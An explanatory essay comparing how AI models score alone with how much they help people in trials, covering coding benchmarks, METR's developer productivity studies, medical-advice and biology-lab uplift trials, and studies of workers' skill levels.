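*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared three versions of GPT-3 with a rival model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo. People used each model through the same interface to hold a conversation, answer questions, solve crosswords, summarize texts and write metaphors. The paper's framework, HALIE, records each session as a trace, which lists what was on the screen at every step and what the user did next.

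Ordinary benchmarks score only the quality of the final output, as judged by someone who did not use the model. HALIE also measures the process and the user's own opinion. For the crossword task, Lee and colleagues counted correct answers and queries to the model, and asked people how helpful the model was and how much they enjoyed using it.

The models did not always rank the same with people as they did alone. The model that did worst alone sometimes matched or beat the others when people used it. But the 1,015 sessions come to only about 50 for each combination of model and task, so some of the ties may have occurred because the test was too small to separate the models.

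In a larger experiment, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 243 people, about four fifths of them computer science students, to write code for 35 minutes with one of seven models or, as a control, without AI. Three models completed code as the person typed, and four answered questions in a chat window. The models could not see the task instructions, so participants had to explain what they wanted.

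Models that scored better on existing coding benchmarks generally made people more productive, especially by shortening the time they needed for a task. The solo ranking was therefore a reasonable guide to which models would help more, but the gaps in productivity were not proportional to the gaps in benchmark scores. The mismatch may come partly from the tasks, since only some of the study's 17 problems came from an existing benchmark.

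Programmers' preferences predicted their performance less well than the benchmarks did. How often they accepted a model's suggestions, or copied code from its answers, correlated with how helpful they thought it was but not with how well they performed. Companies can log acceptances far more easily than they can time finished work. A company that uses acceptances to compare two models may therefore choose the one its users like, even if the other would make them more productive.

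By the time of a CMU (2025) course on code generation, nobody still used any of the models in this study for coding, according to course slides that summarize the experiment. According to the same slides, the benefit of AI help varied with the type of task, for example between data science and interview-style puzzles.

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) used longer tasks: planning a trip, analysing a table of data and surveying research papers. Its developers looked for participants who needed such work done. In one comparison, each person first took strict turns with the AI and then did a matching session without turn-taking. Because everyone did the sessions in that order, practice could explain an improvement in the second. The participants also rated the results themselves. The experiments with real people all used an agent built on GPT-4o, so they could not test whether models rank the same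 when working with people as they do when working alone.

### CentaurEval

*CentaurEval*, a coding benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how well people and AI perform separately and as a team. Its developers wrote 45 task templates at three levels of difficulty in software development, machine learning and data science. Each template starts from an ordinary programming problem. The developers added vague requirements, diagrams, or old code with little documentation to hinder the AI. They also added repetitive coding, or algorithms that most courses do not teach, to slow down an unaided person. An agent running on GPT-4.1 turns each template into individual tasks by varying the numbers, names and setting.

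The developers kept a template only if AI working alone almost always failed the tasks made from it. They first gave 20 of these tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, the model that participants would later use, and rejected the template if the model solved more than one (5%). GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then tried ten tasks each, again with a limit of one success (10%). For 42 of the 45 templates in the final set, none of the three models solved any of the tasks they tried.

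Forty-five people each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4. They had an hour per task. The developers varied the order of tasks and conditions and split the work over two days to limit fatigue. They also ran the AI by itself on 450 tasks, both with no help and with a researcher who fixed technical faults, such as a blocked network port, but gave no advice on the problem. A solution succeeded only if it passed every hidden test of correctness and efficiency.

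| Condition | Tasks solved | Pass rate | 95% interval | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3 of 450 | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% | 19% |
| AI alone, technical faults fixed | 13 of 450 | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% | 30% |
| People alone | 17 of 90 | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% | 34% |
| People with AI | 28 of 90 | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% | 50% |

Uplift and synergy were both 12.2 percentage points, and the AI benefit was 30.4. The intervals for people alone and people with AI overlap, but the same people worked in both conditions, so a paired test is more informative. The developers report a sign test with a p-value of 0.00739. A sign test gives that value when 13 comparisons favour working with AI and two favour working alone, excluding ties. Such a split is unlikely to arise by chance, but 15 comparisons are too few to estimate the size of the improvement precisely.

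The gain was largest on the hardest tasks, where people solved two of 30 alone and seven of 30 with AI. On easy tasks, they solved 11 alone and 13 with AI. These counts are too small to establish that AI helps more as tasks get harder. The average time per task fell from 53 to 47 minutes, but the developers counted every failure as a full hour, so much of the fall reflects the extra successes.

The developers chose one session to illustrate how a team could succeed where the AI had failed. The task was a puzzle in which matching pieces disappear from a grid and the rest fall into the gaps. The instructions left one rule vague and referred to an old program that was correct but far too slow. Working from the instructions, the AI copied the slow method and got the vague rule wrong. The participant told it to ignore the old program and keep removing any available pair. The new program was still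 too slow because it rescanned the whole board after every move. The AI then proposed rechecking only the rows and columns that had changed, and wrote about 200 lines of code to do it. The participant found most of the remaining bugs and the AI fixed them.

Other teams failed because the participant accepted the AI's first, mistaken reading of the problem. Some participants had a sound idea but let the AI pursue a wrong approach for over 40 minutes before checking its work.

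### How much the CentaurEval result depends on its design

The AI-alone score is near zero because of how the developers chose the tasks. They had screened the templates with three of the five models they later scored, so those models could hardly have done well. The published screening results cover only the final 45 templates and do not show how many candidates the developers discarded or rewrote because an AI could solve them. *CentaurEval* therefore cannot show how often teams beat AI on coding work in general.

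The benchmark's results show that an AI which almost never solves a task alone can still help a person solve it. The tedious parts of the tasks probably inflated this uplift, because the developers added them to make people need the AI. Screening out tasks that AI can do alone probably did not, since AI might have helped people even more with those.

No similar test required people to fail the tasks alone. Two experts attempted a sample, but only to check that the tasks were solvable. The developers describe the templates as "intractable for standalone LLMs or humans", but people working alone solved nearly a fifth of the tasks and over a third of the easy ones.

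The AI also looks weaker relative to people under all-or-nothing scoring than under partial credit. With technical faults fixed, it passed 30% of the individual tests on average, close to the 34% for people working alone. Both often produced programs that partly worked, but people's passed every test much more often.

The wording of the tasks matters too. One easy task asks how many whole numbers from 0 to *n* read the same in both directions in binary, as 5 does (101). The developers publish a short summary and explain that the original is "more verbose to make it hard for LLM parsing". A clearer description might have helped the AI without any human partner. Participants rated the tasks 4.07 out of 5 for realism on average, and real instructions are often long and unclear. But a benchmark that relies on confusing wording may stop working once models get better at reading bad instructions.

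Teams also used more tokens than the AI alone, averaging 2.2 million per task compared with 0.5 million. The extra tokens are unlikely to have contributed to the teams' advantage. When the developers gave Claude Sonnet 4 ten attempts at a task, which would take about five million tokens at the same rate, its success rate rose only to 3.11%.

All 45 participants were East Asian students or recent graduates aged 19 to 26 who regularly used coding agents, and the developers caution against generalizing to professionals or other groups. Uplift could be smaller for experienced engineers because they might need less help, or larger because they might be better at noticing when the AI has misunderstood the requirements.

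The experiment paired people only with Claude Sonnet 4, so it cannot show whether the model that performs best alone also performs best with people. It used only models available in Copilot's agent mode on 26 July 2025, which excluded GPT-5 and o3. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model, and they expect AI to solve some of these tasks alone as it improves.

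Nobody appears to have published a re-run with 2026 models. Anyone can give the 450 public tasks to a newer model, but that would update only the AI-alone score, and the model might have seen the tasks in training. If a new model solved half of the tasks alone, it would beat the 31% that teams achieved with a 2025 model, but measuring the synergy of a team using the new model would still require people to work with it.

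### UpBench

*UpBench* consists of 322 jobs that clients posted and paid for on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, in fields such as engineering, writing and translation. The developers chose simple, well-defined jobs with a fixed price. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job that a grader could check quickly, such as a word count or the columns of a spreadsheet. A job counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion marked critical or important.

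In UpBench, an AI agent does the job and a human expert reviews it. The expert marks each criterion as passed or failed and explains why, and the agent gets another try if its work failed.

| Model | First attempt | After one round of feedback | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

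Completion rates rose by 11 to 14 percentage points after feedback. Claude led both before and after. GPT-5 overtook Gemini, but they were about one job apart before feedback and four afterwards, so the change in order means little.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the experts' advice. The developers did not test a second attempt without feedback, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from having another try. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of jobs at its first attempt and 19.0% of the failed jobs it retried. If every job had the same chance of success and each attempt were independent, a second attempt without feedback would have done about as well. That assumption is extreme, because the failed jobs were probably harder than average, but a trial needs to include retries without feedback to show what the experts contributed. The feedback also followed the criteria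 used to judge the second attempt, and a real client may be less precise.

UpBench has no human-alone score either. Freelancers originally completed all the jobs, but nobody graded that work by the same criteria. The figures therefore give a rough upper limit on how much the AI benefits from one round of review, but no estimate of uplift.

The developers also work out when feedback is worth paying for. If a completed job is worth *V*, and a method succeeds with probability *s* and costs *c*, its expected net value is *sV* − *c*. Adding feedback pays off when

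V > (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁),

where 1 stands for AI alone and 2 for AI with feedback. If an expert's review and the second attempt added $10 to the average cost of a job, feedback for Claude would pay off on jobs worth more than about $87 (10/0.115). If a second attempt without feedback would have achieved half the gain, the review itself would add only half as much, and the threshold for paying for it would be about twice as high. The developers' model also recommends leaving the most valuable jobs entirely to people, but they did not measure how often people would succeed at them.

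All the authors work for Upwork, which earns money by connecting clients with freelancers and so has an interest in showing that AI needs human experts. The experts who graded the work were Upwork freelancers. The authors did not measure how closely different graders agreed. They acknowledge these limitations, and also that their agents were basic and had no web access, which may have left more for a reviewer to correct.

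### What is still missing

A more informative benchmark would test people alone, several current models alone, and people with each of those models, all on the same tasks. *ChatBench* came close, but it covered only two models from 2024 and used questions with set answers.

*From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) observes that many evaluations of coding agents ignore how well an agent works with its user, while medical studies already score how AI communicates with patients, and studies of AI tutors look at whether they encourage students. Some newer interactive benchmarks have no human participants. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a coding agent can ask about ambiguous requirements, but another AI agent plays the user and answers. *CentaurBench* also uses language models as its workers.

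The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives several reasons why centaur evaluations remain rare. Researchers who want AI to imitate people, as in the Turing test, may see a human partner as a distraction. Studies with people also take more time and money and are harder to reproduce, and many machine-learning teams have little experience designing experiments. The lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

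AI companies could make team scores more common by publishing them with each new model. The GDPval and FrontierMath results that OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are all for a model working alone. It is unclear whether any laboratory regularly reports, at release, how well people perform with a new model.

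## Randomized trials of work with and without AI

An uplift trial uses random assignment to estimate how much access to AI changes what people accomplish. It produces an estimated effect with a margin of error, usually for one product or a few models, rather than a leaderboard. Most trials don't test the AI working alone, so they can measure uplift but not synergy or AI benefit.

Participants in a trial don't always do what they were assigned to do, which causes problems that benchmarks don't have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several: members of the control group may secretly use a chatbot, people with access may ignore it, and the developer may update the model halfway through. A trial therefore measures the effect of having access to AI, which can be smaller than the effect of using it. If AI saves ten minutes on a task but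 people use it on only half of the tasks where it's allowed, the average saving is five minutes per task.

### Two meanings of "uplift"

Researchers use "uplift" to mean either a gain in useful work, such as better memos or faster programming, or a gain in someone's ability to do harm, for example by building a biological weapon. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organization RAND applies the term to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves it for harmful tasks. OpenAI has occasionally used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, with no person involved.

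Trials of useful and harmful work both subtract performance without AI from performance with it. An employer considering an AI system wants to know what it does for the average worker, and wants to avoid paying for a tool that doesn't help. A safety researcher wants to avoid missing a real effect and worries about a few determined people at the top of the range, so a small average effect is less reassuring.

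### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Early trials mostly found that AI made programmers faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do one complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. In another experiment, AI cut the time programmers took to write a basic web server by 56%. But a web server is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in language models' training data, and writing one doesn't require knowledge of an existing project.

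*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested programmers on their own work instead. METR, the researchers' organization, paid 16 developers $150 an hour to fix bugs and add features in large open-source projects, whose code is public. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal probability. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, writing longer code or splitting one job into several with AI could not inflate the results.

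The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Where they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as

S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saves time.

| Forecast or measurement | Change in time with AI |
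|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, believed afterwards that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. They misjudged only the effect of AI. They were good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times both with and without AI.

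The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw data, but the developers' forecasts indicated that chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The researchers corrected for this to reach the 19% estimate. The developers reported their own times, but screen recordings provided a check on many of them.

### Why AI slowed the developers down

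Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI and so used it where it did not help. They knew their projects so well that it could add little. The projects were old and large, averaging over a million lines of code, and depended on unwritten knowledge the AI lacked. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept.

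In recordings of 74 tasks, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle somewhat more. Some said working with AI took less effort, which might explain why slower work felt faster.

Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed those who had about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. All of this evidence is tentative, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each. The researchers also warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could well save time.

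### The late-2025 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
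| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates point towards a time saving, but both intervals include zero. METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. If his estimate is right, the trial left out jobs on which AI would save 90% of the time.

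Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, for an average of 30%. If he withholds those four from the trial, it will measure a saving of 10%, however carefully the researchers randomize the rest. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to let random assignment decide whether they could use AI.

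Other problems arose after the assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could not say how long the agent's task had taken. Some produced code of different quality with and without AI. METR concludes that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

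An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), allowed the effect to differ between tasks and between developers. It estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall in METR's data. One calculation, deliberately biased upwards to see how large a speed-up selection might have hidden, gave 20%. The author offers none of these figures as a best guess.

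METR is considering several new designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves, which would stop developers from withholding tasks but would lose the realism of the first trial. Or they could assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who most dislike working without AI would be even more likely to decline to take part.

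METR does not appear to have published results from a redesigned trial since. In May 2026, it instead published a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. This fits the earlier distinction between time saved and output gained.

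Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, which measured a slowdown. The two groups were mostly different people doing different work, so both findings could be true. But METR has reasons to think the answers are too high. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions, and METR judged the claims overstated in the two cases where it could look at their public work. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to do so.

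### Medical advice for the public

A trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, is unusual in having a score for the AI alone as well as a control group. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. 1,298 people in Britain each had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search.

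| | Models without participants | Participants with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

These figures come from a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026). Participants with a model did no better than the control group at identifying the condition or choosing what to do, so uplift was zero or negative. The AI benefit was about −60 percentage points for identifying the condition and about −12 for choosing what to do.

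The researchers studied around 30 of the conversations in detail. Participants often left out symptoms or described them wrongly, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Small differences in wording could change the advice. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called it the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent that person to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot told that person to lie down in a dark room.

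About half of the mistakes seemed to come from users, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, though it is not obvious that they were to blame. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that participants often didn't know what to tell the model, whereas a doctor would have asked. The answers also tended to mix good and bad suggestions, so a participant could read the right diagnosis and still choose another. A model can score close to 95% for naming a relevant condition even if many users would not pick that condition out of its answer.

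Developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients, which can make a chatbot look more useful than it is to the public. The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* reports that real participants, unlike simulated ones, often failed to give the chatbot all the relevant information.

The participants were also acting out invented cases. People who are really ill may describe their symptoms more fully because they feel them, or less clearly because they are frightened. OpenAI told reporters that its newer models answer health questions much better than GPT-4o, which it has since withdrawn. But GPT-4o and the other two models already named conditions very well when tested without participants, so a better model could improve only a little on that measure. It would help mainly by asking better questions and giving clearer advice.

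### Novices in a biology laboratory

Trials of whether AI helps people cause harm have to use safe tasks that resemble dangerous ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out a series of procedures relevant to biosecurity. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

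The main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of a core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial therefore found no benefit on this measure, but with only nine successes in all, it could easily have missed a real benefit. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them.

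The researchers later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it, though a modest benefit is more likely than harm. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. These analyses are weaker evidence than the planned one because the researchers had more freedom in choosing them.

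The models had scored better than experts on some biology benchmarks, but specialists wrote most of the questions in those benchmarks. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Practical skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

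Participants who used the models most did not do significantly better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check for this. This could mean the models were not much help, or that four hours of training had not taught people to use them well. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models or more skilled users might do better.

### Making harmful uplift a standard measure

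*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI teams, proposes that AI developers routinely measure harmful uplift. This is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm when they use a frontier model instead of existing tools. Much current safety testing stops once a model produces dangerous text, so it doesn't show whether anyone could act on the text or could have found the same information with a search engine.

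They recommend measuring human-alone, AI-alone and team scores, and letting the people without AI use ordinary tools such as search engines. Their main measure is a ratio,

U = team score / human-alone score,

so a U of 5 means that people perform five times as well with AI.

A ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. If AI raises the success rate from 2% to 10%, U is 5, although only eight more people in a hundred succeed. If it raises the rate from 20% to 60%, U is only 3, but 40 more succeed. On a task that half of the participants complete without AI, U cannot exceed 2. If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite if even one person succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the AI has made a new kind of harm possible, but in a trial with ten people in each group, a single success could easily be luck.

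The standard of proof also depends on which sense of uplift is meant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires a p-value below 0.005 for new claims that AI has an effect. Vaccaro and colleagues accept 0.05 for harmful uplift, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a U of 5. The interval from the laboratory trial ends well below 5, but even a doubling of the number of people who could make a weapon might be unacceptable, and a trial cannot settle that judgment about risk.

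Another weakness is the use of safe tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. Under the proposal, researchers would describe tasks by a common set of features and trust a substitute only if it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. That could still leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check the substitute against the dangerous task itself.

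Large trials take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues would not repeat one for every new model. They suggest using past trials to work out how uplift changes with benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. They would run another trial only occasionally or when the prediction is worrying. This works only if a model's scores when tested alone predict how much it helps people.

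### Better models and the quality of people's work

The most direct evidence on that point comes from two experiments by the economist Ali Merali, who randomly assigned people to different models as well as to work with or without AI. In the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

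The second trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), involved over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a control group. Participants wrote reports, analysed data and prepared slides. Each task paid $15, or $30 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7. People earned $1.24 a minute in basic pay with AI, compared with $0.69 without it, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9.

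Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, or two minutes on a task that took 25 minutes without AI. Merali attributes 56% of this improvement to greater computing power and the rest to better algorithms. This split is uncertain because the estimate for computing power alone could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31), and newer models tend to have both more computing power and better algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

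Work quality followed a different pattern. For the writing and analysis tasks, Merali also had the models answer alone, and the same kind of experts graded those answers on the same scale. People without AI averaged 3.5.

| Models | AI-alone grade | Team grade | AI benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 | +0.6 to +1.0 |
| Strongest | 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

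Tenfold more training computation raised the AI-alone grade by about half a point, but the team grade did not detectably change. Uplift was therefore about 0.8 points whether people had a weak model or a strong one. People improved on the mediocre drafts of the weaker models, but with the strongest, they handed in worse work than the AI would have produced alone.

Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is at most slightly better than their own work, and that they make better drafts worse, bringing them closer to their own level. They may also stop once the work seems good enough. The bonus could have encouraged this, since a 7 paid no more than a 5. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because handing in the strongest models' answers unchanged would often have earned the bonus and saved time. Participants may also have given the models less information than Merali did.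 The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

The plateau is also uncertain. Each model had at most a few dozen users, so the averages are noisy and could hide a real trend. The translators' grades did rise with better models. Perhaps it is easier for a translator to recognize a better sentence than for a consultant to recognize a better report, but neither experiment tested this.

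AI also helped much less with tasks that required other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Total earnings rose by $1.58 a minute on writing and analysis but by only $0.34 on these tasks, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants could use AI only through a chat window, so the result is weak evidence about current agents that can operate the software themselves.

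Merali estimates from the time savings that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. Merali multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects (19.9%), the average gain on those tasks (175%) and labour's share of costs (57%). The 175% figure is based on the assumption that the yearly 8% saving continues. Merali also treats time saved on a task as output gained, but the two can differ greatly, as in Cunningham's example of the lawyer's citations.

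### How well solo scores predicted the results

In the METR and laboratory trials, the published benchmarks covered different tasks from the ones people had to do. Their high scores may have been misleading partly for that reason, and not only because people used the AI badly. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that AI agents working alone could often get the core of a task in the developers' projects right, but left out tests and documentation and broke the projects' style rules. A benchmark that checked only whether the code worked would not have measured the work left for the developers.

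The medical trial and Merali's second experiment avoid this problem because they scored people and AI on the same tasks. In both, a high score for the AI working alone poorly predicted the quality of people's work with it. In the medical trial, the models identified conditions almost perfectly on their own, but participants who used them did not do measurably better than those who searched the internet. In Merali's experiment, the models' own grades rose by two points or more while the consultants' grades stayed level.

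A model's solo performance was a better guide to how fast people worked with it than to the quality of their work. Both groups of professionals worked faster with more capable models, much as the programmers in *The RealHumanEval* did. A buyer can expect a newer model to save more time on short tasks like these, but cannot tell from its benchmark scores whether the work will be better. This is a problem for forecasting uplift from benchmarks. A formula based on Merali's translators would have predicted that better models would also raise the consultants' grades, but their grades showed no such rise.

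## Which human to compare with

The same AI model can help one person a great deal and another hardly at all, so its uplift depends on who uses it. Evaluators therefore have to choose a reference human, a type of person defined by skill and experience with AI, whose performance serves as the baseline.

Suppose trainee lawyers score 30 out of 100 on a set of memos without AI and 60 with model R, while senior lawyers score 85 without it and 87 with it. R's uplift is 30 points for trainees and 2 for seniors. Model T raises the trainees' score only to 45 but the seniors' to 95. If an evaluator tests a mixed group and publishes one average, the result depends on how many of each she recruited.

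| Trainees in the sample | Average uplift with R | Average uplift with T |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.2 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 10.5 |

R ranks above T if trainees make up more than about 35% of the sample, and below it if they make up less. Both rankings are correct, but for different groups of lawyers.

### Who gained most in real jobs

The best-known evidence that novices gain most comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents for a business software company as it introduced an assistant based on GPT-3. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Access to it raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents. The most skilled fifth showed no clear change in speed, and the quality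 of their chats fell slightly. Managers decided who got the assistant first, so this was not a randomized trial, but the results held up in several checks, including an analysis of a small randomized pilot.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial at the online retailer Alibaba, found a similar pattern, with a clearer loss among the highest-rated support agents. The researchers gave a random group of agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution at the start of each chat. They divided the agents into fifths by their customer ratings from before the trial.

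| Agents' earlier ratings | Change in rating (scale of 1 to 5) | Change in dissatisfaction rate | Change in customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 points | none detected |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | −5.1 points | none detected |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | −2.1 points | none detected |
| Fourth fifth | none detected | none detected | none detected |
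| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

On average, chats got shorter and ratings rose, but the best agents did worse. A manager who looked only at the average would have missed this.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The half who had done worse on an earlier test gained more, but the better half also gained substantially. The firm hires only about 1% of applicants, so its weaker consultants might count as experts in another study. Skill bands from different studies therefore aren't directly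 comparable.

The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to develop, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it after the introduction to prompting. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the recommendations written with AI as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

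This loss also depends on the reference human. Most of the consultants could solve the problem unaided, so they had a lot to lose by following the advice, whereas people who would otherwise have guessed might have lost nothing. The results are also older than the publication date suggests. The working paper came out in September 2023, according to the HBS AI Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), so today's models might solve the brand problem.

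*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, in which a random group got a business adviser based on GPT-4. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But the adviser lowered performance by nearly 10% among entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly, and may have raised it by over 15% among those who had been doing well. If the two groups were equally large, effects of −10% and +15% would average 2.5%, which a trial of a few hundred businesses could easily miss.

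### Why the pattern changes

Novices gain partly because AI can pass on what experts know. The software company trained the assistant on its best agents' chats, so new agents received suggestions that resembled experienced colleagues' replies, while experienced agents received suggestions similar to what they already wrote. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones after they got the assistant. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

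Experts may also have little room to improve on the test. The senior lawyers in the example can gain at most 15 points on a 100-point test, while the trainees can gain 70. A harder set of memos, on which the seniors scored 50 without AI, might show a much larger uplift for them. If experts gain nothing, the evaluator should check whether the test could have detected a gain.

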